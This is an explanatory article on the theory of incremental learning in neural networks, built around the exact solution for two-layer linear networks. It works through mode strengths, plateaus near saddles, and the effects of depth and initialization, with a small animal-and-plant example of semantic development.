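# Learning order and covariance strength: the theory of incremental learning in neural networks

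## What the theory claims and the terms it uses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Networks usually learn some parts of a task before others, often with long stretches of little progress in between, and separate copies of a network tend to learn the parts in much the same order. Researchers call this incremental learning. For networks that compute linear functions, they can work out the order from the training data before training begins. The order depends on how strongly each pattern in the inputs varies together with a pattern in the outputs, and the network learns the strongest pairings first.

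### A repeatable order

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each copy started with different random weights and saw the photographs in different random batches. Within a few passes through the data, nearly every copy got most photographs either right or wrong together. With further training, the copies learned to classify more photographs correctly, in a similar order. The order depends on the data as well as on the network, because Hacohen and colleagues also built artificial image sets that networks learned successfully but in a different order each time.

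Language models, which predict the next word of a text, show a similar regularity. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested models on 91 small tasks at many points during training and noted when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. They compared the order in which models learned the tasks across 45 pairs of models, and the rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The agreement held for fixed accuracy thresholds, but not when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score.

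Progress on a single part of a task is often abrupt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked a language model's error on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. The error on a typical token stayed high, then fell sharply over a short interval and levelled off. The drop for a given token came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. The average error over all tokens fell smoothly because different tokens had their drops at different times.

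### Frequency or simplicity

One common explanation of the order is frequency. Gradient descent, the standard training method, responds to the average error over the training data, so a pattern that matters in one example out of ten has about a tenth of the influence of an equally difficult pattern that matters in every example. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain how language models improve. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which training adds in decreasing order of how often they are useful. However, frequency alone does not determine the timing. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two tasks of the same kind, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network learned the frequent task first, but the rare one took only about twice as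 long, rather than ten times, and rapid progress on it began only after the network had finished learning the frequent one.

The other common explanation is that networks learn simple patterns first and add complications later. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews the definitions of "simple" in use and finds no consensus. Some researchers count the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, while others look for the features that a model with few parameters can learn. Others mean functions that change slowly as the input changes, which they call "low-frequency". (This frequency is unrelated to how often a pattern occurs in the data.) *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes that a function is simple for a given type of network if that type can express it with few units.

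In natural data, the two explanations mostly predict the same order. Every text that contains a given three-word phrase also contains the phrase's first two words, so the shorter pattern is at least as frequent as the longer one, and it is simpler by almost any definition. A model that learns word pairs before longer phrases therefore fits both explanations. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks only favour frequent patterns, and that nature, or the way people collect data, happens to make those patterns simple. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that the language model GPT-2 acquires different linguistic behaviours abruptly and in sequence, in an order that matches the expected development of children. This order does not by itself favour either explanation, since the early behaviours may be more common, simpler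 or both. Separating the two explanations requires artificial data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, built a mixture of tasks so that they could set each task's frequency and complexity independently.

### The theory's answer

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the order of learning for a case simple enough to solve. The network is linear with a hidden layer, its weights start close to zero, its inputs vary equally in every direction, and it is trained on squared error in very small steps. The training data determine a matrix that records how outputs vary with inputs. This matrix splits into modes, each of which pairs one direction in the inputs with one direction in the outputs. Under these conditions the network learns the modes from strongest to weakest, and the time it takes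 to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. Frequency and simplicity can both increase a mode's strength, so on this account they need not compete.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, present the result as a standard example of a solvable setting. They note that the exact solution assumes starting weights already aligned with the modes, and they list small starting weights among the factors that strengthen the ordering. Networks in practical use are nonlinear, their inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and their training methods are usually more elaborate than plain gradient descent. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the predicted order remains in these networks.

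### Loss, covariance and modes

A data set with two examples is enough to show most of the terms. Each input x and each output y is a pair of numbers:

- input (1, 1), correct output (3, 3)
- input (1, −1), correct output (1, −1)

The training loss measures how wrong the network is on its training data. With squared error, it is the squared distance between the network's output and the correct output, averaged over the examples. A network that always outputs (0, 0) has a squared error of 9 + 9 = 18 on the first example and 1 + 1 = 2 on the second, so its loss is 10.

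Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small changes to the weights. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and each step moves every weight downhill in proportion to its slope. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (3 − w)². From w = 0, one step of size 0.1 takes w to 0.6. Ten steps of size 0.01 take it to about 0.549, because the slope becomes gentler along the way. As the steps get smaller and their sizes still add up to 0.1, the result approaches about 0.544. Gradient flow is this limit of very small steps. It turns training into a differential equation, here dw/dt = 2(3 − w), which is much easier to analyse than a long series of separate steps.

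Two matrices summarise the data. The input covariance matrix, written Σxx, is the average over the training data of the input times its own transpose. For the two inputs above it is

Σxx = ½ [1 1; 1 1] + ½ [1 −1; −1 1] = [1 0; 0 1],

where a semicolon starts a new row. This is the identity matrix, which means that no input direction varies more than another. Inputs with this property are whitened. If the first input were (2, 2) instead of (1, 1), the inputs would vary four times as much along the direction (1, 1) as along (1, −1), and they would not be whitened.

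The input-output covariance matrix, written Σyx, is the average of the output times the transposed input:

Σyx = ½ [3 3; 3 3] + ½ [1 −1; −1 1] = [2 1; 1 2].

Many papers call Σyx the "input-output correlation matrix". Unlike the usual covariance in statistics, it is computed here without subtracting the means. Saxe and colleagues sum over the examples instead of averaging them, which multiplies every strength by the same factor and doesn't change the order. With whitened inputs, Σyx is the linear function that best fits the data. In this example it fits perfectly, turning (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaving (1, −1) unchanged.

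The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece consists of an input direction, an output direction and a non-negative number, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For the example,

Σyx = 3 × ½ [1 1; 1 1] + 1 × ½ [1 −1; −1 1].

Each pair of directions is a mode, and its singular value is the mode strength, s, which measures how strongly the input direction predicts the output direction across the data. The mode along (1, 1) has strength 3 and the mode along (1, −1) has strength 1. A mode's input and output directions generally differ, though they happen to match in this example. They can even have different numbers of entries, as when a network maps the name of an animal to a list of a hundred properties.

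The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Σyx has rank two. The first piece alone, [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5], has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of (1, 1). A network that learns the modes one at a time therefore goes from rank zero to one to two, and its loss falls in steps.

| Modes learned | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
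| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 10 |
| strength 3 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| strengths 3 and 1 | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 |

A plateau is a period of training in which the loss hardly falls. For example, if the loss stays near 10 for a while and later stays near 1, the training run has two plateaus.

### Why a linear network learns nonlinearly

A linear network with a hidden layer multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then multiplies the result by another, so a single matrix, the product of the two, could compute the same output. If the hidden layer is wide enough, it doesn't change what the network can compute. It does change how the network learns, because training adjusts the two matrices separately while the output depends on their product.

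The smallest case has one weight in each layer, a and b, and computes abx. With one example, input 1 and correct output 3, the loss is (3 − ab)². The slope of the loss with respect to a is −2b(3 − ab), so how fast a changes depends on the current size of b, and how fast b changes depends on the size of a. One gradient step of size 0.01 lowers the loss by less than 0.0001 at a = b = 0.01, but by about 0.32 at a = b = 1. The single-weight model above has no slow start, because a step of the same size from w = 0 lowers its loss by 0.36, and later steps lower it by less.

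At a = b = 0, where the loss is 9, both slopes are exactly zero, so training that starts there would never move. This point is a saddle, which means the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Moving to a = b = 0.1 lowers the loss to about 8.94, while moving to a = 0.1, b = −0.1 raises it to about 9.06. Plateaus often occur near saddles because the slopes there are small.

Small initialization means starting the weights close to zero, so that the network's output is at first close to zero too. With a = b = 0.01, the output for input 1 is 0.0001. This places the network near a saddle and gives quantities that grow at different rates time to separate. For example, if two quantities grow exponentially at rates 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the slower one is only at 0.01 when the faster one reaches 1. If both start at 0.1, the slower one is already at about 0.22 when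 the faster one reaches 1. Timescale separation means that some weights or directions grow so much faster than others that the network learns them at clearly different times.

Training may pass near a series of saddles, with a plateau at each and a rapid drop in loss between them. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and in the two-example data set the saddles lie at losses 10 and 1. Zhang and colleagues describe each stage by its effective width, the smallest number of units that could express what the network currently computes. Depending on the architecture, a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in a text). Suppose a linear network has two hidden neurons with input weights (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second neuron always produces twice the value of the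 first, so one neuron could replace both, and the effective width is one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same architectures can train smoothly, without plateaus, from a different initialization.

### Two meanings of "incremental learning"

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) formally defines learning in stages. Suppose a network has to learn two values, 3 and 1, both from the same small starting value. Learning is incremental if, at some moment, the larger value has reached at least a fraction f of its final value while the smaller is still at most a fraction s of its own. The fraction f must be above three quarters and s below one quarter. (Here s is a threshold, not a mode strength.) With f = 0.9 and s = 0.1, there must be a time when the larger value is at least 2.7 and the smaller is at most 0.1.

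"Incremental learning" also has an older and more common meaning in machine learning. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) study continual learning, in which a network must learn from a stream of data that changes over time. A classifier might train on cats and dogs, then on cows and horses, and the difficulty is to learn the new animals without forgetting the old ones. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of such methods for images, notes that researchers often use "continual learning" and "incremental learning" interchangeably. In that field, the order of the tasks depends on how the data is supplied. In the theory of learning order, the network has the same data throughout training, and the stages arise from gradient descent itself.

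## A two-layer linear network: why stronger modes are learned first

The two-weight network abx learns slowly near zero because the growth of each weight depends on the size of the other. A network with full weight matrices contains many such products, which can interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues found coordinates in which this interference disappears, so the network behaves like separate two-weight networks, one for each mode.

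### From two matrices to one number per mode

Let W1 be the weight matrix from the input x to the hidden neurons, and W2 the matrix from there to the output. The network's error on one example is y − W2W1x. If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient flow gives

dW1/dt = W2ᵀ (Σyx − W2W1Σxx)

dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σxx) W1ᵀ

The examples affect training only through the two covariance matrices, so two data sets that share both matrices produce exactly the same training run from the same starting weights. The expression in brackets measures what the network still has to learn, and it is zero when W2W1 is the best linear fit.

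With whitened inputs Σxx is the identity, and the bracket becomes Σyx − W2W1. The singular value decomposition writes Σyx as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and S has the mode strengths on its diagonal. Saxe and colleagues then describe the weights in these directions, by setting W1 = AVᵀ and W2 = UB. The network itself stays the same, but its equations become

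dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA)

dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ

Each mode i now has one column of A, written aᵢ, which lists the weights from its input direction to the hidden neurons. It also has one row of B, written bᵢ, which lists the weights from the hidden neurons to its output direction. The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is the strength of the mode in the network so far, and training has to bring it up to sᵢ. Written out for one mode, the first equation is

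daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ, with the sum over all other modes j.

The first term makes aᵢ and bᵢ grow together until their product reaches sᵢ. The sum is the interference, which pushes aᵢ away from the output weights of other modes because input direction i should have no effect on any other output direction j.

The interference vanishes if every mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of the others. Saxe and colleagues start the network in this arrangement and show that training preserves it. Only the lengths a and b of the two lists then change:

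da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the two-weight network again, with s as its target. Under these equations a² and b² always grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes, and weights that start equal stay equal. Let θ = ab stand for the learned strength of the mode. Its rate of change is (a² + b²)(s − θ), which for equal weights is 2θ(s − θ). Halving the unit of time absorbs the factor of 2 and leaves

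dθ/dt = θ(s − θ).

### The learning curve of one mode

While θ is small, s − θ is close to s, so θ grows exponentially at rate s. As θ approaches s, the second factor shrinks and growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

θ(t) = s / (1 + (s/θ0 − 1)e^(−st)),

where θ0 is the starting value. It reaches half its final height at

t½ = (1/s) · ln(s/θ0 − 1).

The network learns stronger modes first because each mode's strength is its rate of exponential growth. From θ0 = 0.001, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach the halfway point at times 2.07, 3.80 and 6.91. Halving the strength doesn't quite double the time, because the strength also appears inside the logarithm.

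| Mode strength | Share learned at t = 2.07 | at t = 3.80 | at t = 6.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 3% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4% | 50% |

The starting value affects the wait before the rise but not the length of the rise. Going from 10% to 90% of the final height takes about 4.4/s for any small θ0. If θ0 is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the halfway points move to 3.80, 7.25 and 13.82. Smaller starting weights therefore spread the stages further apart. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that the rise can become arbitrarily short compared with the wait before it.

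### Simulations from random weights

Real training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with the modes. To test the formula in this case, Saxe and colleagues built an artificial data set of 32 input patterns at right angles to one another, each paired with 1,000 output features. A random process on a branching tree generated the features. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden neurons from small random weights and tracked seven of the modes. They also trained a network that applies tanh, an S-shaped function, at each hidden neuron. They measured the strength of each mode in this network during training from the covariance between the inputs and the network's own outputs.

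The formula approximated the learning curves of both networks reasonably well. Over 100 random starts, Saxe and colleagues measured how much later than predicted the halfway points came. They attribute the delay to interference between modes and to the flattening of tanh. They expect how well the formula fits nonlinear networks to depend on the task. A tanh network is almost linear while its weights are small, but the formula should become inaccurate once they have grown.

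Zhang and colleagues explain why the formula works without initial alignment. While the weights are small, the product W2W1 is negligible, and the weights grow exponentially along the directions of the modes. Growth is fastest along the strongest mode, so the weights of every hidden neuron turn towards it. Training therefore produces most of the alignment that the exact solution assumes.

### Without a hidden layer

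A model with a single weight matrix W has no such stages. Its gradient flow is dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx, and with whitened inputs each mode follows dθ/dt = s − θ. Starting from zero, every mode reaches half its final value at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A strong mode grows faster than a weak one, but its final value is larger by the same factor.

When the inputs are not whitened, the learning speed depends only on the inputs. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) show in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* that the error along an input direction with variance σ² shrinks as e^(−σ²t). The error halves in time ln 2/σ², regardless of the mode's strength.

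With a hidden layer, input variance has a different effect. If the directions in which the inputs vary coincide with the input directions of the modes, the equation for a mode becomes dθ/dt = θ(s − σ²θ). The variance changes the final value, which is now s/σ², but the early growth rate is still s. The halfway time is (1/s) · ln(s/(σ²θ0) − 1), so the variance affects it only through the logarithm.

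Linear networks with and without a hidden layer can learn the same modes in opposite orders. Suppose one input direction has variance 4 and the output changes by 0.25 per unit along it, while another has variance 1 and the output changes by 2 per unit. A mode's strength is the variance times the change per unit, so the strengths are 1 and 2. Without a hidden layer, the network learns the high-variance direction first, at time 0.17 versus 0.69. With a hidden layer and θ0 = 0.001, it learns the low-variance direction, which has the stronger mode, first, at time 3.80 versus 5.52.

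The two-layer network and the single matrix learn the modes in the same order when the task is to reproduce the input, because each mode's strength then equals its input variance, but their learning curves have different shapes. Gidel and colleagues trained both models to reproduce vectors of 20 numbers generated from five underlying components and a little noise. The total size of the two-layer network's product matrix rose in steps, one for each component. The single matrix's size rose without steps, because all its components begin to grow at once.

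### Plateaus as low-rank fits

With whitened inputs, the average squared error exceeds its minimum by the sum of (s − θ)² over the modes. In the two-example data set above, with θ0 = 0.001, the strong mode (s = 3) reaches its halfway point at t = 2.67 and the weak mode (s = 1) at t = 6.91. At t = 4 the loss is about 0.9, close to the value of 1 it would have if the network had learned only the strong mode.

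At the saddle with a loss of 1, the network has learned the strong mode perfectly and its weights for the weak mode are exactly zero. Any other set of completely learned modes also gives a saddle if at least one mode is missing and its weights are zero. For example, learning only the weak mode gives a saddle at a loss of 9, but training from small weights does not approach it because the strong mode grows first.

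Training approaches a saddle that contains only the strongest mode, then one that contains the two strongest, and so on. With whitened inputs, the k strongest modes form the best possible fit of rank k. This is also the best fit that a network with only k hidden neurons can achieve, and Saxe and colleagues note that it is the only stable end point for such a network. A wide network therefore pauses during training at the solutions where narrower networks would finish.

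Gidel and colleagues proved this in the limit where the starting weights shrink towards zero. Smaller starting weights delay learning, so the proof rescales time to compensate. In the limit, a mode of strength s jumps from absent to fully learned at rescaled time 1/s, so modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 are learned at times 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Between jumps, the network is exactly the best fit of its rank.

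The network learns the next mode by the same mechanism as the first. Zhang and colleagues show that, near a saddle, the remaining small weights again follow the early-training equations, with the learned modes removed from Σyx. The strongest remaining mode therefore grows fastest. Nonlinear networks can also move from saddle to saddle, but the covariance does not always determine their learning order.

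The claim about best fits depends on whitened inputs. When input variances differ, learning a mode with strength s and input variance σ² lowers the loss by s²/σ², so the strongest mode does not always lower it the most. Suppose one mode has strength 2 and variance 4, and another has strength 1.5 and variance 1. The first lowers the loss by 1 and the second by 2.25, but the network learns the first one earlier if the starting weights are small enough.

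The number of stages also cannot exceed the rank of Σyx. A linear network with a single output has at most one mode, so this mechanism produces at most one stage, however many inputs the network has.

### Modes of nearly equal strength

The stages are distinct only if the strengths are far enough apart. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much of the second mode is already present when the network learns the first. Let the starting weights have size ε. Weights along the strongest mode grow as ε·e^(s1t) and reach order one at about t = (1/s1) · ln(1/ε). By then, weights along the next mode have grown to order

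ε^(1 − s2/s1).

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if the second mode is half as strong as the first, and about 0.5 if it is nine tenths as strong. In the second case, the network learns both modes largely at the same time, with no clear plateau between them. Smaller starting weights reduce this overlap only slowly. At a ratio of 0.9, they would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵ to bring the value down from 0.5 to 0.03.

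Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with three modes whose strengths followed a power law. As they made the strengths more equal, the plateaus became shorter. With exactly equal strengths, only the first plateau remained, and the network then learned all three modes together. The number of hidden neurons made little difference as long as there were enough for all the modes.

The theory can therefore reliably predict the learning order for a real data set when the modes differ greatly in strength, but among modes of almost the same strength, small differences in the random starting weights can decide which one reaches its halfway point first.

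### More layers

Saxe and colleagues extended the equation to networks with more weight matrices. Suppose there are L matrices, aligned so that each mode passes through all of them without mixing, and each contributes the same factor a. The learned strength is then θ = a^L, and it follows

dθ/dt = L · θ^(2 − 2/L) · (s − θ).

This equation describes the model without a hidden layer when L = 1, and it is the two-layer equation before the change in the unit of time when L = 2. The middle factor is θ^(4/3) for L = 3 and approaches θ² as L grows.

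Extra depth slows the start of learning and separates the modes more sharply. With θ0 = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 reaches its halfway point at a time of about 3.5 with two matrices and 9.1 with three, both in the original unit of time. With two matrices, a small θ grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. With three or more, that percentage rises as θ grows, so a mode that is slightly ahead pulls away from the others.

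The difference shows in how large the second mode is when the first reaches 1. The figures below leave out the slowdown as a mode nears its final strength, and θ0 is the starting value of the whole product, not of a single weight.

| Starting value θ0 | s2/s1 | Second mode, two matrices | Second mode, three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

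Gissin and colleagues proved how this difference affects the starting value needed for incremental learning, which they define as the larger value being nearly complete while the smaller has barely begun. As the two strengths approach each other, the required starting value shrinks exponentially with two matrices but only polynomially with three or more. For strengths 1.1 and 1, with thresholds of 90% and 10%, their bounds require θ0 to be below about 10⁻¹⁰ with two matrices, while about 10⁻⁷ is small enough with three. Each matrix then contributes a factor of about 0.00001 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Separate learning stages for modes of similar strength are therefore much more plausible in deep linear networks than in shallow ones.

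The slower start need not make very deep networks impractical. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and chose the best step size for each depth. When the networks started from aligned weights, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error levelled off as depth increased, but it kept growing when they started from ordinary random weights scaled to preserve the size of signals on average.

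### Large or unbalanced starting weights

The effect of large weights is easiest to see in the equation for the whole product W = W2W1. With whitened inputs it is

dW/dt = W2W2ᵀ(Σyx − W) + (Σyx − W)W1ᵀW1.

The matrices W2W2ᵀ and W1ᵀW1 scale the speed of learning in each direction. When the weights start near zero, so do both matrices, and they grow only in directions that the network is already learning. This feedback separates the modes in time. In a wide network with large random weights, both matrices start close to a multiple of the identity and hardly change during training, because the weights need to change only slightly to fit the data. The equation is then approximately dW/dt = c(Σyx − W) for some constant c, as in a model without a hidden layer, and the network learns all the modes at the same rate.

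Researchers call this the lazy regime, because the hidden layer represents the inputs in almost the same way throughout training. In the rich regime, the hidden representation changes to suit the task. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) locates the boundary between the two regimes for very wide networks. If w is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, the critical size for a typical initial weight is 1/√w, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. If the initial weights shrink more slowly than this as the network widens, training starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and the reverse is true if they shrink faster.

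At a fixed width, the change is gradual. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus became shorter as they increased the size of the random initial weights, and that at intermediate sizes the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. Large random weights remove the stages because they cover all directions at once. However, stages can occur even with large initial weights if those weights have low rank. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with such weights plus a small random perturbation, the loss first fell quickly and then went through plateaus.

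A near-zero output at the start does not guarantee that modes are learned in stages, because the balance between the layers also matters. If a = 10 and b = 0 at the start in the two-weight equations, the output is exactly zero, much as it is with small weights, but a² + b² is already 100 and hardly changes while b grows to about s/10. Every mode of moderate strength then reaches its halfway point at about time 0.007. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the two-layer equations for a range of such imbalances in *From Lazy to Rich*. When the imbalance is close to zero and the weights are small, each mode follows the S-shaped curve. When the imbalance is very large, each mode follows an exponential curve whose speed depends on the imbalance and not on the mode strength. They also show that a common way of setting random starting weights comes close to a fixed imbalance of this kind in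 very wide networks.

### The assumptions and how far later work relaxed them

The exact solution of Saxe and colleagues assumes squared loss, very small training steps, whitened inputs, and starting weights that are aligned with the modes and balanced between the two layers. The solution doesn't require small starting weights, but the separate stages depend on them. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes.

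Balance is the least restrictive of these assumptions. Saxe and colleagues show that the learning time stays roughly proportional to 1/s when a and b differ slightly. With small random weights, a and b are usually close, because two random weight vectors with many entries have similar lengths.

Jacot and colleagues dropped the assumptions of alignment and balance, and allowed any smooth convex loss instead of only squared loss. They proved that, as the random starting weights shrink to zero, the network leaves the first saddle along the path that a network with a single neuron per hidden layer would take. The gradient of the loss at zero output replaces Σyx, and its largest singular value must be unique. The result holds with certainty for up to three weight matrices and with probability at least one half for more. They could not prove the later steps, so they stated them as a conjecture.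 In support, they trained a network with four weight matrices to fill in a partly hidden 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, and its loss went through three plateaus.

Dominé and colleagues also allowed weights that are not aligned with the modes and described all of training, but they still needed whitened inputs and a fixed relation between the layers. Gissin and colleagues replaced vanishingly small starting values with finite ones and, for two matrices, extended their result from gradient flow to ordinary gradient descent. Gidel and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent still learns the modes in order if the step size is small compared with the strengths and the gaps between them. Other optimizers change the equations.

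Of the theory's assumptions, whitening is the one that natural data most clearly violate. Saxe and colleagues extended their solution to inputs that vary along the same directions as the modes, with any variances. Gidel and colleagues later allowed this match to be approximate and measured the mismatch on three image collections, on a scale where 0 means that an assumption holds exactly. It was 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 0.17 for a reduced version of ImageNet. On a similar scale, the distance from whitened inputs was about 0.7 for all three. The data therefore fit the weaker assumption much better than whitening, especially for MNIST and CIFAR-10. But their bound on the resulting error grows very quickly with training time, so a small mismatch does not guarantee the predicted order for weak modes, which the network learns last.

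## A small set of animals and plants: frequency and simplicity in one number

Mode strength is easier to interpret when the inputs and outputs stand for familiar things. In their theory of semantic development, Saxe and colleagues let each input stand for an item, such as a canary, and each output for a list of the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. They wanted to explain how children acquire concepts, including why children generally tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish, and why their knowledge can change abruptly after long periods of little change. A table of items and properties also helps in comparing frequency with simplicity, because both are easy to count in it.

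### Four items and seven properties

The smallest useful table has two animals and two plants. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
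| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives each item as a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a 1 in the item's position and 0 elsewhere, and must output the item's column of the table. If each item makes up a quarter of the training examples, Σyx is the table divided by four and Σxx is a quarter of the identity matrix. No input direction varies more than another, so the network learns each mode independently, as it does with whitened inputs. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with 16 hidden neurons on this table multiplied by a constant, and their formula matched its learning curves.

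The mode strengths can be computed by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two with its partner and one with each item of the other pair. For a split between two categories, the squared singular value is an item's total overlap with its own category, including itself, minus its total overlap with the other category. This gives (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3 for animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for canary and salmon and for oak and rose. The remaining mode treats all items alike, and its squared singular value is the sum of an item's overlaps, 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

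The singular values of the table are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1. Dividing them by four gives mode strengths of about 0.66, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.25. The next table lists the halfway times for a starting value of 0.001, and the output the network would give for the salmon if it learned each mode completely before starting the next.

| Newest mode | Strength | Halfway time | Salmon can move | Salmon can fly | Salmon can swim | Loss |
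|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| common to all items | 0.66 | 11.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| animals or plants | 0.43 | 17.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| canary or salmon, oak or rose | 0.25 | 27.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After learning the first mode, the network outputs the average column of the table for every item. It then learns to separate animals from plants and, much later, the members of each pair. The two splits within pairs have exactly the same strength, so the theory does not predict which one the network learns first.

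Every item is equally frequent, so item frequency can't explain why the coarse split comes first. The order depends on how a network learns the table, because a network without a hidden layer would reach the halfway point of all four modes at the same time, t = 2.8.

### A salmon that can fly

The network's output for "salmon can fly" rises at first, then falls back to the correct value of 0, even though no training example pairs salmon with flying. It rises because the network first learns about items in general and then about animals in general, and one of the two animals flies. If the network learned the modes one at a time, the output would reach 0.25 and then 0.5. With a starting value of 0.001, the modes overlap in time, so the output peaks at only about 0.38, near t = 21. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 0.5.

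Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. The total error never rises during training, but the fastest way to lower it can make the answer to one question temporarily worse. Saxe and colleagues also prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such errors, because each of its outputs moves steadily towards its final value. An observer can therefore look for these errors as a sign of learning in stages, without computing any singular values.

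### Larger hierarchies

Because the four-item table is so small, its learning order might be an accident of the properties chosen. To rule this out, Saxe and colleagues generated properties by a random process that resembles evolution on a tree whose leaves are the items. Each property starts as +1 or −1 at the root and has a small probability of flipping along every branch, so items with a recent common ancestor agree on more properties. They proved that in such data, broader splits always have larger singular values than finer ones. When each branching point has many branches, the time to learn a level of the tree grows roughly with the square root of the number of branching points at that level. By this estimate, if every branching point has sixteen branches and similarity increases by equal amounts from level to level, each finer level takes about four times as long to learn as the one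 above it.

Rogers and McClelland had earlier seen this progression in simulations of a nonlinear network. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory reproduces this sequence.

Language models also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial grammar had learned the middle level of its word categories by step 69,000, but not the most local ones, which it had learned by step 134,000. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 separates classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, early in training, and then gradually learns how individual verbs behave. Here too, the broader pattern is the more frequent one.

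In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) offer an account of learning order that does not use frequency. They build a matrix that records only whether each word ever follows each context, then subtract each context's average. In a small data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", the strongest mode of this matrix separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They derive the order of learning from the two-layer linear theory by assuming squared loss and a freely adjustable representation for every context, neither of which holds for real language models.

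### Coherent categories

Psychologists call a category coherent if its members have much in common and differ clearly from everything else. Dogs are a coherent category, unlike blue things. Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as the singular value of its mode, so by definition a deep linear network learns more coherent categories faster.

They also worked out when a network can find a category at all in noisy data. Suppose there are N_o items and N_f properties, and a hidden category consists of K_o of the items and K_f of the properties. Within the category, an item has a property with probability p, and everywhere else with the lower probability q. For large data sets, success depends on a single number,

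C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If C is 1 or less, the learned mode is unrelated to the category. Above 1, the mode matches the category better as C increases. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has C ≈ 1.26, so the network learns it at least partly. A category of 80 items and 20 properties has the same C, so more items can make up for fewer properties that vary together, and vice versa.

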